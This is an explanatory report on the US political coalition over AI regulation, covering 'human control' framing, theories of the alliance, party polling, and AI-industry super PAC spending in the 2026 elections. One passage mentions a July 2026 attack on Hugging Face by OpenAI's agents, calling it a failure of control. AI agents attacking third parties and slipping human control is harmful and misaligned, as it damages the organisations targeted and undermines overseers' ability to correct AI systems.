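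FLI's phrase "race to replace" is broad by design. It covers jobs and relationships, and Richardson reports that Anthony Aguirre also called the race to superintelligence a race for power. A pastor, a union official and an AI researcher can each pick the part they care about. According to Dawn, FLI also used the appeal to humanity in "Protect What's Human", an $8 million advertising campaign in five states. The phrase does not specify when replacement is bad, and few people would object to a robot replacing a bomb-disposal officer.

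The phrase "human control" is more misleading. Researchers mean that people can correct an AI system or switch it off, whereas Bannon asked Stokes whether the "tech bros" or the American people would run the country. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its chief executive perfectly, it would largely solve the researchers' technical problem, but for Bannon and Sanders this could be the worst outcome. Bengio and Russell want public control too, but their research on controllable AI would not guarantee it.

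Protecting children has the most consistent meaning of these shared aims, though the emphasis still differs. Sanders worries about loneliness and cites a Common Sense Media poll in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had used AI for companionship. Hawley focuses more on sexual content and self-harm, and wants companies to consider users' ages. Civil-liberties groups have long objected that age checks make adults identify themselves too.

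### Three theories of the alliance

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article, mainly using examples of judges who agree on how to decide a case but disagree about the principle behind it. With such agreements, people can cooperate without asking each other to give up their deepest beliefs. Sunstein also discussed the reverse, in which people accept a general principle, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

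The 2025 campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws fits the first pattern well. Governors wanted to protect their powers, parents wanted to protect children, and both wanted Congress to delete the same provision. The charter amendment in Upper Sandusky worked the same way. Much of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* fits the reverse pattern, because its signatories accept principles such as shared prosperity but would apply them very differently.

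Opponents who agree to delete a clause or block a building can act at once, but people who agree on "meaningful human control" still have to negotiate a law. Sunstein's idea does not explain why opponents reach such agreements on AI but rarely on issues such as health care. One likely reason is that AI companies have given many groups a grievance at the same time.

The economist Bruce Yandle offered a more cynical theory in 1983, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave the laws a respectable argument. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they made money while their legal competitors were closed.

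In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cast AI safety campaigners as Baptists and the heads of some AI companies as bootleggers, who would profit from rules that kept out smaller competitors. Stokes makes a similar accusation against Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, as does Bannon when he warns of a cartel.

Yandle's theory fits demands for licences and audits better than it fits the moratorium fight or a ban on superintelligence. Some AI companies support some regulation. In the moratorium fight, though, large technology companies opposed the moral campaigners. The clearest commercial interest on the campaigners' side was the country music industry, which wanted to keep Tennessee's law on copying artists' voices. A ban on superintelligence would stop leading AI companies from building what they say they want to build.

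Critics on the right sometimes accuse the campaigners themselves of being paid. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, from the partisan newsletter The Dossier, claims that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, built a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. It presents Allen's recruitment to Humans First as the cleverest part of the operation. Wealthy donors have paid for a good deal of AI safety campaigning, but Allen had written a book against transhumanism before Humans First existed. And a donor who sincerely fears extinction is more like a rich Baptist giving out of conviction than a bootlegger seeking profit.

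Horseshoe theory, usually credited to the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Faye, holds that the far left and far right resemble each other more than either resembles the centre. Sanders and Bannon seem to be good examples. Stokes writes that the populist right and the "woke Left" share an enemy in a small group of billionaires, and this shared enemy helps explain their vocabulary.

Horseshoe theory explains the rest of the coalition much less well. Susan Rice and the businessman Richard Branson are not on the political extremes, and neither are many of the legislators who sponsor AI safety bills. The theory would also predict more sympathy from the World Socialist Web Site, which is well to the left of Sanders but condemned him for appearing at the same assembly as Bannon. It also makes it harder to notice that Sanders and Bannon want very different governments.

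### The left's dispute over extinction

Some of the strongest objections to talk of extinction come from the left. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, wrote an influential 2021 paper with two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. When FLI called for a pause in 2023, the four replied that the harms came from people and companies using AI now, and listed the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They said FLI's letter spread the same hype as the companies did.

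Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Claims that AI will save humanity and claims that it will destroy humanity both make the product sound immensely powerful. This may impress investors and distract regulators from what companies are already doing. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council similarly criticizes the "doomers" for imagining superintelligence as a "quasi-magical entity".

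The criticism also applies to forecasts about jobs. Stokes notes that when Anthropic's Dario Amodei says AI could do most work, he is also telling investors that his market is as large as the world's wage bill. Sanders distrusts AI executives but repeatedly uses their predictions as evidence. If those predictions are largely advertising, his case for urgent action loses some of its support.

But a prediction that works as advertising can still be true. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio is a professor. Neither has Amodei's reason to exaggerate what a company's next model can do. There is also evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential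 risks did not make participants less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also made it harder to treat loss of control as a purely future problem. It was both a present harm and a failure of control, though it falls far short of proving that AI will kill everyone.

Gebru's side can still fairly complain about priorities, because the declaration leaves out discrimination by algorithms, the subject on which she built much of her career. FLI did give the subject some time at its September assembly, where the actor Ashley Judd discussed AI's bias against women, according to Shepard and Birnbaum.

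Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, endorsed the declaration even though she told The Guardian in 2023 that there was no more evidence for existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950. The Future of Life Institute listed her among the endorsers but gave no reason for her decision.

Meredith Whittaker's career suggests one reason she might have endorsed the declaration. She co-founded the AI Now Institute, and EPIC's *Meredith Whittaker* credits her with drawing attention to surveillance and to the concentration of resources that modern AI requires. The declaration opposes monopolies and would give people control over their personal data. Signatories need to agree only with the spirit of its principles, so she could accept the prohibition on superintelligence as a check on powerful companies without expecting anyone to build superintelligence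 soon. Or she may now take the risk more seriously. Either way, her endorsement does not show that the critics as a group have changed their minds.

Sanders has gone further than Whittaker. Axios wrote that his bill put him on the side of the "doomers", while others still regarded doomerism as another form of hype. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, describes the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". A reader who doubts that anyone will build such machines may still agree that AI oligarchs should be stopped, and can avoid that part of the argument over doomerism.

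### Hostility to technology, or to business

Libertarians and the tech right explain the alliance more simply, as they think Sanders and Hawley have both turned against progress or successful companies. Faster, Please!, a pro-technology newsletter, accused Hawley of presenting the AI revolution as "mostly a transhumanist plot" by elites to displace working people.

Townhall's *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (2026) makes the economic case against a ban. On a podcast in November, the investor Steve Eisman asked Sanders whether he knew that stopping all AI data centres would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that the companies "should have thought about that" before investing so much in a dangerous technology. Townhall argued that he would accept guaranteed suffering to prevent a speculative disaster, and compared this trade-off to those made by the Soviet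 Union and Mao's China.

The headline overstates what Sanders admitted. He agreed that AI significantly affects the economy, but not that a recession was certain. Still, his answer was flippant about people who would lose their jobs in a downturn, many of them presumably the workers he wants to protect. He needs a better answer to defend his moratorium. This criticism applies less to a ban limited to superintelligence, because companies could keep building and selling other kinds of AI.

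Neither hostility to technology nor hostility to large technology companies describes the whole coalition. Moore wants AI tools quickly, Bovard told the conservative conference not to "cower in a Luddite crouch", and Hawley calls AI a tool that people can use for good or ill. Hostility to the companies describes Sanders and Bannon better, but it hardly fits Branson or Kendal.

Stokes thinks both sides complain about water, electricity and jobs mainly to weaken the billionaires. He has a point about water, since by his estimate American data centres use only about 0.2 per cent of the country's fresh water, although a large one can still strain a dry town's supply. He also dislikes concentrated power, but he would spread AI as widely as possible, with models that anyone can run and modify. That could weaken the large companies, but a safety researcher might object that it would make dangerous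 systems impossible to recall.

### What the shared words leave unsettled

The two sides disagree most obviously about the size of the state. Sanders wants a new federal department for AI. Bannon told Inskeep that he had spent a decade calling for the "deconstruction" of the administrative state, and he praised Musk's cost-cutting project as a chance to take down some of the regulatory apparatus. Bannon now wants the government to restrain some of the world's richest companies, which would be difficult with fewer regulators. A presidential order avoids the need for a new law, but someone would still have to inspect the laboratories.

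Rules on speech could divide the coalition too. Hawley would repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Kendal wants to keep ideological influence out of AI, whether from Beijing, Silicon Valley or Washington. Sanders worries about deepfakes that distort what candidates say. A ban on political deepfakes would require officials or judges to decide what is deceptive, and conservatives who think technology companies censored them might not trust those decisions.

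Sanders and Bannon are closer on China than their speeches at the assembly suggested. The data-centre bill Sanders wrote with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, would stop exports of AI chips to countries that do not regulate AI sufficiently, according to Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bannon also wants to withhold chips from China. But under Sanders's bill China could presumably regain access by regulating AI, whereas Bannon objects to Communist Party rule itself. Sanders also wants American and Chinese scientists to share technical information and agree on "AI redlines", according to his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, while Bannon would send Chinese researchers home.

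They would also have to decide who gets the money if AI makes its owners much richer. Hawley has moved some way from traditional Republican economics. In June 2026 he told his party to choose between the boardroom and "the worker and the family and the small town" (Josh Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026). Bannon is closer to Sanders than many Republicans are, since he wants to raise taxes on the wealthy and lower them for the working class. But giving workers a fifth of every large company's stock is a much bigger change than raising taxes, and a free-market conservative like Kendal would probably regard it as confiscation.

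## What surveys show about party and AI risk

In polls from 2025 and 2026, Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI, and majorities of both want more rules for it. The political opponents who sign declarations together therefore have support from voters in both parties on this point. Republicans and Democrats differ more over whom they trust, and few of them put AI among the issues they care about most.

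### Similar levels of worry

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults by Pew, a non-partisan research centre. In the survey, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI. Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

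The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI has risen since 2021, when it was only 31 per cent. Among Republicans, the share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. The two trends may therefore have been crossing rather than converging. The parties had apparently not moved far apart by July 2026, when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that almost identical shares of each thought AI risky for society, though those shares include people who thought it only "somewhat" risky.

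Most people also want more regulation. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring how regulated AI should be, 48 per cent answered "much more" and 27 per cent "somewhat more". These answers were easy to give because the question did not mention any drawbacks of regulation.

In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80 per cent to 9. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so it had little reason to exaggerate support for going slower.

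A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 gave respondents a stronger reason to favor speed, which was to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten still preferred a careful approach, though Republicans were more willing than Democrats to move quickly (Balara 2025). Tech Brew (2025) lists other polls, from the University of Maryland and UMass Amherst, in which the parties largely agreed.

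The table below ranks seven questions by the gap between the parties. Some of the figures come from other surveys. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a December poll by Navigator, a progressive research group. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram published some of the results by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI.

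| View | Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| AI is risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | 84% | 85% |
| AI needs more regulation | Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | 59% | 63% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 79% | 88% |
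| AI models should go through a formal review | Fort Worth Star-Telegram, June 2026 | 64% | 76% |
| Worried that AI will cost them their job or working hours (employed people only) | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 32% | 50% |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 54% | 34% |

The parties are closest on general worry and furthest apart on jobs and on competition between countries. The gap on jobs may partly reflect the kinds of work each party's voters do. The last row matters more for the coalitions, because many Republicans evidently want both safety rules and American leadership. Josh Hawley and David Sacks can therefore appeal to the same voters, Hawley on safety rules and Sacks on American leadership.

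### Trust depends on who is in power

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop it responsibly. It had asked the same questions in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence.

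| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The simplest explanation for the first row is the change of president. Democrats lost confidence in the government when Trump took office, and Republicans gained some. When asked about the government's ability to regulate AI, many people probably think of whoever is running the government.

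The second row is worse for the coalitions. Sanders and Bannon agree most readily when they attack AI companies, and in 2024 their voters distrusted these companies equally. Two years later there was a 12-point gap. A small majority of Republicans still distrusted the companies, but opinion was moving away from Bannon's position. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in a company-reputation survey, in which 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year.

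The wording of these questions makes a large difference. In March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, and 38 per cent of Republicans expressed distrust, according to Anderson and Bishop. Eleven months later, 61 per cent of Republicans lacked confidence in "the U.S. government" to do the same job. That many Republicans probably did not turn against Trump's government in between. They probably think better of their country than of its government, and the two surveys also offered different answer choices. In the March survey, 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36 per cent trusted the United States.

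So voters who agree that AI should be regulated may still reject a particular regulator. The kind of executive order Bannon wants would give the power to regulate AI to an administration that most Democrats do not trust with it.

### The Future of Life Institute's polls

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a poll with its 2025 statement on superintelligence. In the poll, 64 per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

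The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI one day and people who never would, and the statement's signatories are divided in the same way. The 5 per cent includes only people who took the most permissive position. Nearly a third of adults belong to neither group, so comparing 64 with 5 makes opinion look more one-sided than it was.

The Future of Life Institute polled again on 19 and 20 February 2026, two weeks before it published its declaration. *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main pair, Statement A described a future in which AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, nobody gains too much power, children and privacy are protected, and companies answer for the harm they do. Statement B described one in which AI progresses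 fast, the government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred Statement A by 80 per cent to 10.

Asking people to choose between two statements like these removes the bias caused by some people's tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. But each statement here combines several ideas. A voter who wants children protected and also wants rapid progress on medical AI has no answer that fits. She would probably choose A, since B includes nothing on children, and FLI would then count her among the 80 per cent who want "strong oversight" and "clear limits". Statement A also mentions no drawbacks, such as higher costs or delays to useful products.

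For individual principles, FLI simply asked people whether they agreed. Sixty-nine per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support, 9 per cent disagreed, and 22 per cent took no side.

FLI was also campaigning on the result, which it called "a clear mandate for policymakers". It wrote both the principles and the questions about them, and it had little incentive to look for wording that would lower its numbers. But it weighted the sample to match the 2024 presidential vote and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, such as questions about politicians who do not exist.

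The broad finding seems right, because Gallup got almost the same split, 80 to 9, from a question that did mention slower development. Majorities of both parties' voters also agreed in FLI's poll, where 89 per cent of Harris voters and 73 per cent of Trump voters chose Statement A. Support for a ban is less certain, because Gallup and Fox News asked about rules and caution, which a person can want without wanting to ban anything. Few of the people who agreed with FLI's principle can have been thinking of foreign inspectors in American data centres, which the most detailed version of a ban would require.

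### Perceived risk and left-right ideology

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested more directly whether ideology shapes these opinions. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. They first asked people how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The American average was 5.4, slightly above the average for all seven countries.

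Lundgren and Tallberg then compared different groups' answers while holding constant the other characteristics they had measured, such as country, age, education and trust in government. Each coefficient is a difference in points on the seven-point scale, so a coefficient of 0.63 for people who consider AI a risk means that they scored 0.63 points higher than otherwise similar people who consider it an opportunity.

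| Group | Comparison group | Difference in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI more as a risk | Sees AI more as an opportunity | +0.63 |
| High education | Low education | +0.66 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over | Aged 18 to 34 | +0.60 |
| Left | Centre | +0.09 |
| Right | Centre | −0.04 |

Left and right differ by 0.13 points, about a fifth of the difference associated with perceived risk. Neither ideology coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero. This is consistent with people forming views on AI regulation independently of their general politics.

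Education, income and age predict support for regulation about as well as perceived risk does. Support also does not rise steadily with worry. People in the middle of the risk scale scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw AI as an opportunity, perhaps because people with no strong opinion choose the middle of every scale. People who call AI risky can be expected to want rules for it, because the two questions measure closely related attitudes. The coefficient therefore does not show that making people more afraid would make them support regulation.

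The way Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology is a bigger problem for applying their results to American politics. They averaged answers to three economic questions, on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so a Bannon supporter who wants higher taxes on the rich might be classified as centrist or left-wing. The coefficients also combine data from all seven countries, so they don't show whether Republicans and Democrats agree.

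The main part of the study was an experiment in which each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose a proposal aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and one aimed at innovation about 44 per cent. Because the features were assigned at random, this 12-point difference is an effect of the proposal's aim. The other two features had effects only about a quarter as large.

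Respondents on the left and right made similar choices. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected the left to favour government rules more strongly, but found only a modest difference. Americans preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, so advocates of a treaty on superintelligence still need to persuade people that rules should be international. Over 40 per cent of the Americans failed a demanding attention check, but careless answers do not explain the results, which were slightly stronger across all seven countries among people who passed.

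*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), by contrast, analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment. The study grouped people by the party they intended to vote for, so party loyalty may divide opinion even where economic beliefs do not. However, Germany has more parties than the United States, and the survey was conducted early in the public debate.

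### What happens when Trump takes a side

The proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not mention any party or politician. Real proposals usually come with a partisan cue, a signal from a party or its leader that shows supporters which side is theirs.

One poll included such a cue. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the AI policy group, told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before its release. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 77 per cent were in favour and 13 per cent against. But the poll does not measure how much difference Trump's name made, because ARI included it for everyone instead of leaving it out for a random half of the sample. The previous question asked about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, which probably increased support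 for testing.

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 64 per cent of Republicans supported a formal review, but this result cannot replace the missing half. Trump's name might explain the 13-point difference, but the two polls also described different policies and sampled different groups.

Experiments on other subjects suggest the effect could be large. In a study published in 2019, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump backed a liberal policy on issues such as the minimum wage, and told others that he backed a conservative one. The Republicans tended to move towards whichever policy they heard he supported, especially if they knew little about politics.

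Most people also know little about AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, only about 23 per cent correctly answered three simple questions, one of which asked them to pick out an AI company. Yet in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 American adults, 68 per cent considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI.

All these surveys of attitudes to AI predate Trump's "hoax" post of 14 September 2026, so they cannot show whether Republicans became less worried afterwards. The exit polls of 3 November came later but covered data centres, which most Republicans opposed in their own community even though Trump had praised them. Many Republicans evidently disregarded his view on a matter that affects their own town and electricity bills. They might more readily accept his word on extinction, which they cannot check.

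### A low priority that neither party owns

People can want AI regulated without considering it a top issue. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81 per cent considered it essential or important for candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But neither question made voters choose between AI and other issues, such as food prices. Russell and colleagues report that when Navigator asked people about their top issues, few chose AI.

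Extinction came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of worries about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The foundation is an AI safety group and would presumably have preferred a different result, which makes the finding more credible. However, a ranking shows only which fears are greater, so someone who puts extinction last may still worry about it. More ordinary dangers are easier to picture. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 per cent of respondents in Pew's February 2026 survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

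There is little evidence that fear of advanced AI decides votes. In their polls on the 2026 election, NBC and TrueDot asked how much data centres had mattered, either alone or together with AI, but neither asked separately about loss of control over AI.

Voters also do not clearly trust one party more than the other on AI. In the Navigator poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats on the issue and 25 per cent trusted Republicans, which leaves about half the public without a preference. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, and 22 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans said that she would have done about the same on AI regulation, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that either party could gain "if they can convince the public that they have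 the correct approach".

The public is therefore best described as not yet sorted by party. Americans broadly agree that AI needs rules, but agree much less on who should write them. Nearly half want AI "much more" regulated, so it would go too far to call them uninterested. Sanders and Bannon can both truthfully say that their voters share their concern, but those voters might not stay on the same side if party leaders told them to choose. Trust in AI companies had already begun to divide along party lines by February 2026, seven months before Trump's "hoax" post.

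## Company money, elections and pressure from the president

Two networks of political committees with money from the AI industry spent more than $100 million on the 2026 elections. The network that opposed strict regulation could split the left-right coalitions by making politicians in both parties afraid to join them. The other network wanted more regulation and could hold the coalitions together by rewarding politicians who joined. Trump separately put pressure on Republicans. The AI companies did not oppose all regulation, though, and asked for some themselves.

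### Where the election money came from

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025. Super PACs must name their donors, and Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that its main committee took in $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

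NOTUS reported that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but that total included affiliated non-profits. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) also gives $125 million, based on later filings, but seems to count Andreessen Horowitz's gifts twice. The 2025 filing lists the firm's $25 million once under its own name and again under its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Citation Needed, which tracks political money, counted $75.8 million across the network's three super PACs in July 2026.

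Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, lead the rival network, Public First. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, and newspapers widely assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements. In April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with campaign finance law, the company admitted that it had ruled this out, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and says the same restriction applies (Anthropic, 2026).

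The restriction may matter less than it seems. A non-profit like this cannot make election work its main activity, which usually means keeping it below half of total spending. Anthropic's $40 million for public education therefore lets Public First Action spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Some of the education also looks a lot like campaigning. One advertisement said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

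The totals below come from several counts. Two Axios articles, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), cover the first half of 2026. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's count of spending on federal candidates, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives post-election figures.

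| Date | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $50.3 million received by the main committee | Little disclosed |
| 30 June 2026 | $31.5 million left in the main committee | Over $80 million raised, by its own count |
| 20 October 2026 | About $34 million spent | About $39 million spent, possibly including allied groups |
| After the election | At least $54 million spent | Over $63 million spent, by its own count |

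The last two rows are not directly comparable, because the final totals may include state races and advertisements that CNBC did not count. Leading the Future's money was hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

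Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Koltai found that Leading the Future's money paid for one advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience, and many of the two networks' advertisements did not mention AI. The networks want allies in both parties, but they were paying to make the parties' voters angrier with each other. People who saw these advertisements would not have learned that left and right agree on anything about AI.

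### Alex Bores and the most expensive contest

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district. He wanted to require reporting and independent safety tests for advanced AI, and later proposed taxing AI to pay workers who lost their jobs.

Leading the Future set out to defeat him in the primary. It ran advertisements attacking his past work for Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, and the donations he had received from its employees. The group took its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Brown's defeat gave other politicians reason to worry about such spending.

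Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the main spending by outside groups and donors.

| Who paid | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | To defeat Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy, part of Public First | To elect Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | To elect Bores | $3.3 million |
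| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | To elect Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | To elect Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

Later counts put Jobs and Democracy's spending at about $15 million. Bores lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, with 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.

The result is weak evidence of Leading the Future's influence, because Lasher had been the favourite all along. He had Bloomberg's money and the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the governor, Kathy Hochul. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and 31 per cent the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll, but every poll in May put the gap at four points or less, and some showed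 him ahead.

The attacks may therefore have helped Bores by making him famous and attracting donors, or they may have stopped him from gaining even more. Nobody can separate the two effects, because his allies spent more than twice as much as his attackers in the same weeks. It is equally hard to show that the allies' $19 million was worth it, since much of it arrived late and he finished four points behind, about where the less favourable May polls had put him.

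Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally either. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them. He had also promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, which would hurt the industry more than the RAISE Act does.

The victory also drew strong objections from OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million. He said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at the company, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

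### Results in both parties

After New York, both networks spent far less on contested races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by a few days before the November election, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to general election contests that either party could win. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates expected to win anyway.

| Race | Candidate | Supported by | Result |
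|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, South Carolina | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future, over $4.1 million | Lost |
| US House, Montana | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future, over $500,000 | Lost |
| Governor, Florida | Byron Donalds, Republican | Leading the Future, over $2 million | Won |
| US House, California | Scott Wiener, Democrat | Public First | Won |
| US House, Colorado | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Public First | Won |

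Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* adds that Laurie Buckhout, a Republican supported by Leading the Future, lost a House race in North Carolina. When NDTV Profit published its count, 41 of the network's 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races undecided. Public First won 10 of 17. These rates are very weak evidence of which side spent its money better, because a group can win nearly every race it enters by choosing safe seats, and many of the winners had no real record on AI.

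The two sides did not choose candidates along party lines. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in his primary, while Public First's Republican committee spent nearly $857,000 on his opponent, Scott Singer. Public First also supported Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah who has introduced a bill on nuclear-related risks from AI. Republicans like her may be more willing to work with Democrats on safety if they know they will have financial support. This is probably the best argument that Public First's spending helps a cross-ideological coalition.

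The most important effect of super PAC spending may be that legislators who see what happened to Bores decide not to write AI bills. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians". A campaign of intimidation could therefore work well even if it lost most of its contested races, though its effect would be hard to measure because nobody counts bills that were never written.

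Some of the candidates Leading the Future helped do not seem intimidated by the network or indebted to it. Donalds, whom Trump had also endorsed, came out in favour of state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose, and McAdams called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress now fear voters more than they fear the industry's money. He may be right about votes that attract national attention. But most AI bills never reach a vote, and a company that only wants to delay a bill in committee may need the support of just a few members.

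### Trump's accord and the Republican critics

A Republican who wants limits on AI has more to fear from Trump than from Leading the Future. Trump's endorsement can decide a primary, and his super PAC, MAGA Inc., is much richer. Public Citizen's *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that MAGA Inc. received 19 per cent of reported corporate donations in the midterms. That is about $140 million, more than the two AI networks spent combined.

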